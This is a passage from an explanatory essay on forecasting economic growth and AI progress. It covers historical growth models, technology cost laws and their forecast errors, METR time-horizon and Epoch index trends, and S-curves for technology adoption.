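Von Foerster probably did not really expect the population to become infinite, and TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported as much. The paper's subtitle made the forecast conditional on the population growing as it had for two thousand years, so in Popper's terms it was closer to a conditional prediction than to a prophecy. Von Foerster and his coauthors wanted governments to prevent that growth from continuing, and calculated that holding the population steady would require cutting the birth rate by about half.

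In an October 2026 retrospective in *Science*, Javier Birchenall reviewed the formula's early successes and its eventual failure. Rocha (2026) replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that Birchenall had missed the joke. Rocha, who had discussed von Foerster's original paper with him, says its point was that extrapolation fails when people can adapt. This clears von Foerster of naivety, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to extend a similar curve as a serious forecast.

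At least one reader saw at the time how the condition might fail. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) describes a letter, found in von Foerster's papers, that a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, wrote to him in the month his article appeared. She told him that overpopulation would soon be under control if women could have only the children they wanted. She had no data on world population, but she knew women who had been through unwanted pregnancies, and this inside view was a better guide to the next sixty years than 24 data points covering two millennia.

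#### What the early successes were worth

The doomsday formula passed out-of-sample tests. According to TechSpot, it did better in the 1960s and 1970s than conventional demographic forecasts, which repeatedly came out too low. Someone choosing a forecasting method by its track record in 1975 might well have chosen the formula.

But those tests could not show that growth would keep accelerating. If the population had grown from 3 billion in 1960 at a steady 1.8% a year, roughly the rate of the late 1950s, it would have reached 4.9 billion in 1987. The doomsday formula gives 4.7 billion. The actual figure was about 5 billion, so a plain exponential did at least as well. The population had not yet doubled since 1960, and exponential and superexponential curves look much alike over so short a period.

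The margin of error did not protect the forecast either. It runs until the middle of 2032, so the forecast technically has more than five years left, but the margin only measures how precisely the data determine the date if the equation is right. It leaves out the chance that the equation will stop describing the world, which was almost the entire risk here.

An older forecast gave nearly the same year. The American historian Henry Adams, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), supposed that each phase of human thought lasts the square root of the previous phase's length. If a mechanical phase ran from 1600 to 1900, an electric phase would last √300, or about 17 years, and an "ethereal" phase about 4 more, so thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Adams added that if the mechanical phase lasted until 2000, the limit would come around 2025. The agreement between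 the two forecasts means little, because Adams's date depends on measuring time in years. In decades, the mechanical phase lasts 40 units, the next phase √40, or 6.3 decades, and the last about 2.5 decades, which puts the limit in 2088.

### Roodman's model of world output

Population growth slowed, but output growth slowed much less, since output per person kept rising. In the model that projects an explosion around 2047, Roodman used gross world product instead of population because he thinks output better indicates the capacity for innovation. He wrote the paper in 2020, with data up to 2019, and posted it as a preprint in May 2026.

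The model adds random shocks to the equation above, so a plague or a lucky invention affects everything after it. Roodman simulated many alternative histories starting from 10,000 BCE. In one, the economy exploded before 3000 BCE, and in others it had not done so by 5000 CE. Almost every path explodes eventually, so chance mainly affects when the explosion happens.

Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. The 95% range for the explosion is 16 years either side of 2047, and the chance that it never comes is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman says these figures leave out uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure. Von Foerster's margin leaves it out too. The omission matters most for the 1 in 10^69 figure, because it is so extreme.

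A rough version of the model can be compared with 2026. Without the random shocks, and with t_c fixed at 2047,

growth rate in 2026 = 1 / (0.55 × 21) = 8.7% a year

World output has been growing at around 3% a year. In the same formula, 3% growth corresponds to an explosion about 61 years away, in the 2080s. If growth stayed at 3%, the formula would always put the explosion about 61 years away.

This simplifies the model a lot. In the full version, 2047 is only the median date, and a run of bad luck can delay the explosion by decades, so a few slow years do not refute the model. Roodman ran a better test, a series of hindcasts. For each of 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, he checked where the actual figure fell in the range of simulated outcomes. If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly across the range, in no particular order.

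Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, so only 5% of simulated paths were higher. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had data from the early industrial revolution by then. The chance of three consecutive results above the 90th percentile somewhere among 14 is about 1%. All four figures since 1990 were at low percentiles. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the earlier trend implied, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

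Output per person in the United States has grown steadily since 1820, by about 1.7% a year. Roodman does not treat this steadiness as decisive, and points out that it is hard to explain. When people, machines and technology all respond to the size of the economy, standard growth models almost never produce steady growth unless the modeler assumes it. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than its recent record suggests, and that it could collapse as well as explode.

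### A smooth curve or a few jumps?

The hindcasts fit better with an account in which growth is steady for long periods and occasionally jumps to a much higher rate. The economist Robin Hanson proposed it in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). In round numbers, the economy of hunters and gatherers doubled every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 years and the industrial economy every 15 years. The jump to farming made growth about 280 times faster, and the jump to industry made it about 60 times faster. Another jump within that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson estimated faster industrial growth and got a doubling time measured in days.

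Hanson also noticed that the economy grew by a factor of a few hundred in each phase before the next one began. In Roodman's data, world output was about 100 times larger in 2019 than in 1820. At recent growth rates it will be 200 times larger around 2040 and 400 times larger around 2060, so the next phase might begin in the middle decades of this century. But this estimate is based on only two completed phases, and Hanson claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new phase within a century.

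The choice between a curve and jumps depends partly on whether growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. Garfinkel (2020) reviewed the evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and found almost none that it was. The early figures are extremely unreliable. Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Archaeological datasets do not clearly show acceleration either, and the better ones are slightly at odds with it. The modern rise in growth could just as well be a single transition.

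A modest error in early population estimates can make a slowdown look like an acceleration. Kremer's series has about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth rose from 3.8% a century before the year 1 to 6.3% a century after it. If the true population in the year 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, growth instead fell from 4.2% to 3.5% a century. Estimates of early output do not provide a separate check. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE, for example, is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year.

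Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He accepted that the data from 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but thought that this removed only one piece of evidence for smooth acceleration. He estimated that the period Garfinkel examined makes up perhaps a third of the evidence that could distinguish the two accounts. From 1500 onwards, where the data are best, growth rose over several centuries. He argued that a model of three fixed growth rates fits this rise badly, even though it has more adjustable numbers and so ought to fit better. He added that people mostly believe in separate agricultural and industrial revolutions because of the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects elsewhere.

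Roodman defends the smooth curve with theory as well as old data. Ideas spread, and larger populations produce more of them, so growth accelerates without a special cause for each revolution. This is a fair reason to take the curve seriously, but the theory only implies that growth accelerates (B is above zero) under certain conditions. To forecast a date, a forecaster also needs to know the value of B and whether those conditions still hold.

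Garfinkel is right that the premodern record cannot establish that growth accelerated along a smooth curve, and Christiano is right that it does not establish that growth rose in jumps either. Their disagreement matters less for forecasting AI than it may seem, because on both accounts growth has sped up enormously in the past, and there are too few cases to predict when growth will speed up again.

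### Reasons to expect slower growth

The Russian historian and sociologist Andrey Korotayev instead interprets the singular date, when a fitted curve becomes infinite, as an inflection point around which acceleration turns into deceleration. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), he examined lists of major turning points in the history of life and humanity, which seem to come faster and faster. The curves fitted to these lists become infinite in the late 2020s.

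Population growth did break from its earlier pattern, but well before 2026, when that pattern would have reached infinity. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, and the number of people added each year peaked around 1990. The date at which a pattern reaches infinity is therefore at best a late limit on when it must break. The lists of events are also weak data, because whoever compiles a list decides which events count, and people tend to remember more of the recent ones.

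Studies of productivity offer a challenge with better data. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) present evidence that productivity growth is additive, meaning that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than by the steady percentage economists usually assume. Philippon argued for this earlier in *Additive Growth* (2022). If a productivity index starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% in the first year but by only 1% fifty years later, when it stands at 200.

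Additive growth is the same equation with B = −1, since y^(1+B) is then constant. Productivity would grow more and more slowly in percentage terms instead of exploding. Total output could still grow faster than productivity, because people also add machines and workers, so additive productivity growth does not imply a B of −1 for gross world product. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that the process behind the old acceleration is still operating and that growth will soon start accelerating again by itself.

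Philippon found that the additive pattern has breaks. Over several centuries, the yearly gain stayed constant for long periods and then rose to a new level, as it did in Britain around 1830. A forecaster who accepts additive growth can therefore still expect AI to cause another break, but the data since the last break do not show how large the next one would be or when it would come.

### How AI could restore the feedback

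AI could bring back accelerating growth by removing its dependence on population growth. Scott Alexander's widely read essay *1960* (2019) explains that wealth used to support more people, who produced more ideas and so more wealth, but this loop stalled when richer societies stopped having more children. Alexander argues that if AI could do research, a company could turn money into researchers by buying computers. More output would then pay for more AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output further, however many children people had.

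Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as growth in world output of at least 30% a year, fast enough to double the economy every 2.6 years. The report finds that many standard growth models predict growth of this kind if machines can replace people in essentially all work, including research. Its case for explosive growth therefore does not depend on the disputed figures for ancient population.

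A simple example shows why full replacement matters so much. At present, giving each worker more machines brings smaller and smaller gains, because the number of workers does not keep up. If machines did all the work, doubling them would double output. Suppose machines produce a third of their own value each year, owners reinvest 30% of output in new machines, and 5% of machines wear out. Then

growth rate = 0.30 × 1/3 − 0.05 = 5% a year

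If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 0.30 × 2/3 − 0.05 = 15% a year. In the fully automated economy, this increase in the growth rate is permanent, so a series of such improvements makes growth accelerate. Today, a single improvement of this kind would raise output but increase growth only temporarily.

The conclusion is much weaker if some tasks still need people. If people have to do a tenth of the work in every product, and nothing can substitute for it, even infinitely fast machines could raise output at most tenfold. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti study such bottlenecks, which they call weak links, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They fit a model to the history of automation in the United States and project it forward. In their projection, growth accelerates slowly, and output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the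 acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060.

Their calibration assumes that future automation will resemble past automation in important ways, which people who expect explosive growth deny. A bottleneck also limits how far output can rise more than how quickly it gets there. A tenfold increase over twenty years would mean growth of about 12% a year, faster than Roodman's formula gives for 2026. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, models how advances in one field of research speed up work in others. In their model, automation can cause explosive growth if those feedbacks outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The main questions are how much of the work machines can take over and how hard it is to do without the rest, and a curve of world output can't answer either.

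Gross world product might also give little warning of an acceleration. Christiano suggests that an apparent jump can come from a small part of the economy that has been growing quickly for some time. An automated sector that doubled every year or two would hardly affect world growth while it was small. Once it made up a tenth of the economy, it would add around 5 percentage points, and a year or two later around 10. Someone watching for an AI-driven acceleration would therefore learn more from that sector's growth than from gross world product.

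The long record shows that growth of 10% or 30% a year can't be ruled out just because no modern world economy has come near it. An economist in 1700 could have ruled out 3% on the same grounds, and would have been wrong. But the history of growth does not show whether the next acceleration will come in 2035, in 2090 or never. Population growth once sustained the feedback behind accelerating growth. AI would have to sustain it by replacing researchers and other workers, so the date depends on when AI can do that.

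## Trends in the cost and performance of single technologies

Measurements of AI itself might show when AI will be able to replace researchers, which world output can't. Forecasters have long extended trends in single technologies, such as the price of solar panels or the number of transistors on a chip. Dozens of technologies have usable records, compared with only one world economy, so researchers can check how often such trends continued.

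### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law originally described transistor counts, which Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, predicted would double about every two years. Researchers now also use the name for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−rt)

where r is the rate of improvement. Wright's law relates cost to production instead of time. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed in 1936 that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

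cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b), so a b of 0.32 means the cost falls by 20%. The resulting line is called an experience curve because the usual explanation is that people get better at making a product as they gain experience. Ford's Model T followed Wright's law quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

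Suppose a battery costs $100 when factories have made 1 million of them, and the cost falls 20% each time cumulative production doubles. It will cost $80 after 2 million, $64 after 4 million and about $51 after 8 million. If cumulative production doubles every two years, it reaches 8 million after six years. Moore's law, with cost falling 10.6% a year regardless of production, also gives about $51 after six years.

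Wright's law and Moore's law are equivalent when production grows exponentially. Wright's law makes cost proportional to x^(−b), where x is cumulative production. If x grows at a rate g, so that it is proportional to e^(gt), then cost is proportional to e^(−bgt). This is Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, at a rate r = bg. Data from such a period therefore fit both laws equally well. They also don't show whether growing production lowered the cost or the falling cost increased sales, and so production.

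The two laws give different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially. If the battery factories kept making about 2.8 million a year from then on, the cost ten years later would be about $17 under Moore's law and $32 under Wright's. Companies have likewise been spending more on AI every year, so a steady trend over time does not show how fast AI would improve if spending leveled off.

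### How well the trends continued

In 2013 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues used cost and production records for 62 technologies to run hindcasts of six such laws. Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law was "not far behind", according to the abstract, as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). The near tie is expected, because the two laws give similar forecasts when production grows exponentially, as it tended to for these technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws' errors one by one and found that they were usually similar in direction and size.

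Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far wrong such forecasts tend to be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a trend:

log cost next year = log cost this year + average yearly change + random shock

A forecaster using this model starts from the latest cost and continues at the average rate of the past m years. Shocks accumulate, so a bad year pushes up every later cost. For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

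(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

in units of the technology's squared yearly volatility. The τ comes from shocks that have yet to happen. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend, and it grows with the square of the horizon because a wrong slope does more damage the further one extends it. The factor in front corrects for having to estimate the volatility from a short record. Taking square roots gives the typical error, here in multiples of the yearly volatility:

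| Years of change in the record | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.1 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

If a technology's cost typically deviates from its trend by 10% a year, a ten-year forecast will typically be off by a factor of about 2.2 when based on the five-year record and 1.5 when based on the 16-year record.

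Farmer and Lafond then tested the formula on historical data for 53 technologies. They used only six years of data for each forecast, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, because years of faster and slower progress tend to cluster. After they allowed for this, the spread of errors matched the model well. Forecasts improved with longer records, up to 16 years, the longest they compared in detail.

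This is far better evidence than anyone has for a curve of world output, but Farmer and Lafond chose their sample with hindsight. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. A forecaster with six years of data would not have known which ones to drop. The remaining 53 are also not fully independent. About three quarters are chemicals and metals, and many of those records come from a book published in 1972, so they cover the same postwar boom and stop before the oil shocks.

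The technologies also improved at very different rates. Over 150 years the price of coal moved up and down by a factor of about three with no long-term trend, while solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. There is therefore no useful base rate for how fast technologies in general improve. The hindcasts support the narrower claim that a technology that has been improving steadily will probably continue at a similar rate, with forecast errors of a known size.

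Farmer and Lafond applied their forecasting method to solar modules, which had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. They expected the fall to continue, but put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test of Moore's law in which researchers fitted it to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. Every later count up to 2018 fell inside the forecast range, but the test was easy because it used 44 years of data to forecast only four.

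#### Experts against trend lines

Models based on Moore's and Wright's laws have predicted the costs of six energy technologies better overall than experts did, although people who know a technology well might be expected to see when its trend is about to change. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) collected probability ranges that experts had given in earlier years, made model forecasts from the same period, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the 2019 costs more often, and their middle estimates were closer.

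Almost all the forecasts, by experts and models alike, underestimated how far costs would fall. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, as governments adopted policies that favored the new technologies. By contrast, progress had been slightly slower than expected in Farmer and Lafond's longest-range forecasts, so forecasters have no standard correction to apply. The experts' ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than the models', even though the experts had less reason to be confident.

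#### A trend only a few years old

Many AI trends are two or three years old, which is a serious handicap for forecasting. When the forecast horizon τ equals the record length m, the formula's τ²/m term equals τ, so misjudging the trend contributes as much error as all the future shocks. In a ten-year forecast from two years of data, misjudging the trend contributes five times as much error as the shocks.

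If a technology's progress follows a random walk, adding data points within a two-year period does little to improve the estimate of its average yearly change. That estimate depends only on the first and last values, because the values in between cancel out. Thirty AI models released over two years therefore provide only two years of evidence about the slope of the trend, even if they form a convincing line on a chart. The extra points do help to estimate volatility and average out measurement errors.

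Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster did so more erratically. Transistor costs fell by about 40% a year with a yearly volatility of 0.24 in log terms, while DNA sequencing costs fell by 57% a year with a volatility of 0.83. By some measures, AI has been improving faster than either, so even a forecaster who trusts the trend should allow for large errors.

### How often does a technology jump?

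Random shocks in this model are mostly modest, but a few technologies have jumped far beyond their trends. The first nuclear weapons, for example, released far more energy per unit of weight than the trend in explosives predicted. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such cases to help judge whether AI might make a sudden jump too. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and a new machine beat it by 220, the jump would be about 110 years.

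*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 technological trends. In these trends, ten events clearly added more than a century of progress at once and five others added between ten and a hundred years. The project's main page, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), lists 53 events whose jumps were smaller or depended more on how they were measured.

AI Impacts found ten large jumps in 37 trends, but it did not pick the trends at random. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes how people suggested technologies that they thought might have jumped, and AI Impacts did some quick research and then looked more closely at the promising ones. This kind of selection can raise the apparent rate of jumps enormously. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 technologies had a large jump, and people suggest 15 of those along with 25 others. The study would find jumps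 in 15 of 40, or 38%, when the true rate is 2%.

The same post tried to get a better estimate of how common big jumps are by starting from a list of 50 technologies. Its author found 12 that seemed to have had big jumps, and guessed that a third of them would survive the sort of scrutiny that AI Impacts applied. That gives about 4 in 50, or 8%, which the author thought might still be too high. This rate covers each technology's whole history, so if the histories averaged a hundred years, there would be less than one jump per thousand years of history.

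The low rate is less reassuring for AI than it looks, because the measure depends on how fast the technology was already improving. A jump of about 10% is a century of progress for a technology that improves by 0.1% a year, but one that doubles every seven months would need 17 doublings, a more than 100,000-fold increase, to jump ahead by even ten years. An AI system could therefore shock all its users and still fall far short of the threshold.

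### The time horizon of AI models

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks a measure with a trend of this kind. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the model usually works several times faster than a person.

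METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve, roughly of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when t equals h, so h is the time horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

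In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour, and it had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. Twenty months at that pace gives

1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

for November 2026. That month Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The old trend would have reached 27 hours around December 2027, so progress was about 13 months ahead of it.

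The forecast was right that horizons would keep growing at least exponentially, and it was much more accurate than a forecast of no change. But it was too low by a factor of almost four. Farmer and Lafond's formula suggests that an error this large is not extraordinary. If the horizon were as erratic as the cost of DNA sequencing, a 20-month forecast from a six-year record would typically be off by a factor of about 3.4. The record up to 2025 looked steadier than that, so most people extending it would have been too confident.

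#### Should a forecaster use the recent trend?

Growth showed signs of speeding up before 2026. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Extrapolating from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 gives about 11 hours for 20 November 2026 with a 210-day doubling time, and about 25 hours with a 135-day one.

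The short, recent record gave a better forecast than the long one, although longer records had given better forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts. A long record is better when the process is stable, because it averages out more shocks, and worse when the process has changed. It's easy to pick the right window afterwards, but in August 2025 nobody could be sure whether the process had changed, because a few months of fast growth could have been luck.

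#### Are the old and new tasks comparable?

METR had to change its tasks because the models were getting too good at them. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that by early 2026 the leading models could do nearly all of an expanded set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the problem for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR estimated to have a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 tasks were thought to take people longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with this set of tasks.

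Harder tasks solve this problem, but a model's horizon also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. Two tasks that each take a person ten hours can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, depending on how clearly the instructions define success or how often similar problems appear in its training data. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR 2026). The forecast of 7 hours was for tasks like the original ones, and the figure of 27 hours came from different ones, so the factor of four between them is only approximate.

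Human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the earlier data, allowing for people who failed and for tasks that few or no people completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, since a plausible systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affected every task equally would not change the trend. If it affected only the new tasks, the true horizon could be about 12 hours, still well above 7. The post could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

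### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks stop being useful within one to three years because models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. It uses models tested on more than one benchmark to link old tests with new ones.

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the index scores of the 13 models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year. Epoch published the data, as of 1 September 2026, and a forecast of 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174.1.

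Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. The previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, was also above the trend line. A score of 174 is about five months ahead of the trend and at the edge of the range, so the forecast was roughly right about the level, but its pace may have been too slow. Two models are not enough to show that the trend has changed.

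The trend had changed before, in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Until then the record had risen by only about 6 points a year. Extending that earlier trend to November 2026 gives a score of about 146, which OpenAI's o3 passed in April 2025. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have used the later trend, because the method behind it was not yet public.

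Index points also have no natural unit, so a straight line on this scale does not mean that AI became more useful by equal amounts each year. Combining the benchmarks differently might turn the line into a curve. The time horizon is easier to interpret because it is measured in hours, although an extra hour does not always represent the same increase in difficulty.

AI may now be speeding up its own progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and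 much uncertainty remains.

If the estimate is right, the older technologies are a poorer guide to AI, because better ethylene did not help people find cheaper ways to make it. Computer chips are a closer match because engineers have used computers to design better chips for decades. Yet the doubling of transistor counts did not keep speeding up, partly because each doubling was harder to achieve than the last. AI's performance trends cannot show in advance whether AI research will get harder fast enough to have the same effect.

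### From a higher score to an automated job

Extending these trends is a reasonable way to forecast the next few values of a metric. Many people also want to use the same chart to predict when AI will replace programmers or scientists. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes this further step, which people who share the time-horizon chart often imply but don't defend.

METR gives several reasons why a model with an eight-hour horizon can't do every job with an eight-hour day. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people who are new to them, and someone who knows the project would often be much faster. The tasks are mostly in software and related fields, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to score. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged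 the whole of the work instead of running automatic tests on it.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to paid work, because it tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. The best model still failed at about five out of six projects, months after METR had measured horizons of around 12 hours on software tasks. If the success rate kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would pass 100% in about April 2027, so growth must slow before then.

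Research also depends on judgment, which METR's November update tried to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on problems with checkable answers, but it is much harder to train one that way to choose promising research questions. A trend on checkable tasks may therefore be weak evidence of progress in research judgment.

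To turn a trend in time horizons into a date for automation, a forecaster has to decide what horizon would be enough. Cotra points out that projects lasting months usually break down into smaller pieces that different people can do. If AI agents could divide and coordinate work this way, a horizon of about 80 hours might be enough for very large software projects. If the work depends on one worker keeping the whole project in mind, the required horizon might be closer to 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. If horizons start at 27 hours and double every 3.6 months, they would reach 80 hours in about May 2027 and 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028. With the old seven-month doubling time, the dates would be October 2027 and the middle of 2030. Better measurements could narrow the uncertainty about the doubling time, but a forecaster needs to know how the work is organized to choose between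 80 and 2,000 hours.

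## How new technologies spread

An AI model that could do a programmer's job would change little until firms bought it, connected it to their systems and gave it real work. Anyone forecasting AI's effect on the economy has to estimate how long this takes. Economists have measured how dozens of technologies spread through more than a hundred countries. But people use the word "diffusion" for several different things, and some took decades longer than others.

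### From invention to productivity

Electric power in American factories shows how far apart the stages can be. Inventors had built practical dynamos and motors by the 1870s, and first use followed by 1882, when Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York. Wide use took decades longer. Electric motors provided less than 5% of factories' mechanical power around 1900 and about half around 1920. Intensive use came in the 1920s, when many owners rebuilt their factories around motors, and productivity in manufacturing did not surge until then. Someone who predicted in 1882 that factories would "adopt electricity" within twenty years would have been right about first use but decades too early about the rise in productivity.

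Wide use and intensive use are especially easy to confuse. A firm where one employee consults a chatbot every other week counts as an AI user in the Census Bureau's survey, and so does a firm where AI agents handle most customer calls. The effect on productivity depends on how much people use the technology as well as on how many use it. Roughly,

gain in output per hour = share of working hours that involve AI × gain during those hours

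Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If every worker in a country did the same in a 40-hour week, and got 20% more done in those 1.5 hours, output per hour would rise by 1.5/40 × 20%, or 0.75%. That gain would be hard to find in national statistics, even though every worker used AI.

### The S-curve

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, trace the standard model of wide use to Zvi Griliches, who studied how American farmers took up hybrid corn. Griliches fitted a logistic curve, the most common kind of S-curve:

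share using the technology = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, k is the speed, and t₀ is the date when use reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest.

Economists have two main explanations for why adoption follows an S-curve. People may learn about a technology from those who already use it, or potential users may differ, so that the technology becomes worthwhile for more of them as it gets better or cheaper. Both can produce an S-curve, so a curve that fits the adoption data well does not show which explanation is right. A better AI model could bring in many firms at once if they are waiting for AI to become good enough for their work, but it would have less effect if they are waiting to see how well AI works for other firms.

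The marketing scholar Frank Bass published a widely used version in 1969, which allows for people who adopt independently as well as people who imitate others:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted, so 1 − F is the fraction who have not. Those who have not yet adopted do so at a rate p on their own, plus a rate qF that rises as others adopt. If p is zero, the model gives a logistic curve.

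Suppose p is 0.02 and q is 0.4. At the start, the adoption rate is 2% of the eventual market per year. When a quarter of that market has adopted, the rate is (0.02 + 0.4 × 0.25) × 0.75, or 9% a year. It peaks at about 11% after seven years, when just under half have adopted, and falls to 3.8% when only a tenth are left.

#### Why early data leave the ceiling open

Both models need a ceiling, and early data contain very little information about it. Far below the ceiling, the logistic curve is almost the same as

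M × e^(k(t − t₀))

which is plain exponential growth. Doubling M and moving the midpoint later by (ln 2)/k leaves this expression unchanged. A forecaster can therefore estimate the speed from early data, but not where growth will stop.

The Census Bureau's survey of American firms has this problem. In the data that Kent Applied charts, the share using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Logistic curves with very different ceilings can pass through both figures:

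| Ceiling | April 2026 | October 2027 | October 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20.5% | 31% | 40% |
| 60% | 20.3% | 34% | 56% |
| 100% | 20.2% | 35% | 80% |

The survey gave 19.8% for early April. The three curves differ by only 0.3 percentage points for that date, less than the survey often moves from one two-week period to the next, so the data are no basis for choosing among them. Their forecasts for 2027 are also fairly close, but for 2031 the highest is twice the lowest.

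This weakness has shown up in real forecasts. Griliches estimated ceilings well below 100% for hybrid corn in several southern states, but when the economist Robert Dixon returned to the subject in 1980, adoption there had gone well past them. In 1997 Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien found that when researchers fit the Bass model to only part of a product's history, the estimated ceiling tends to be close to the number of people who have adopted so far, and it rises as more data come in. Bass had one famous success, correctly forecasting that American sales of color televisions would peak in 1968. But S-curves generally work best once growth has started to slow, when much of what people wanted to predict has already happened.

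The ceiling on adoption, which is the number of firms with a use for AI, can also move as the models improve. A curve fitted to firms' use of AI in 2026 holds this number fixed.

### Adoption lags in 139 countries

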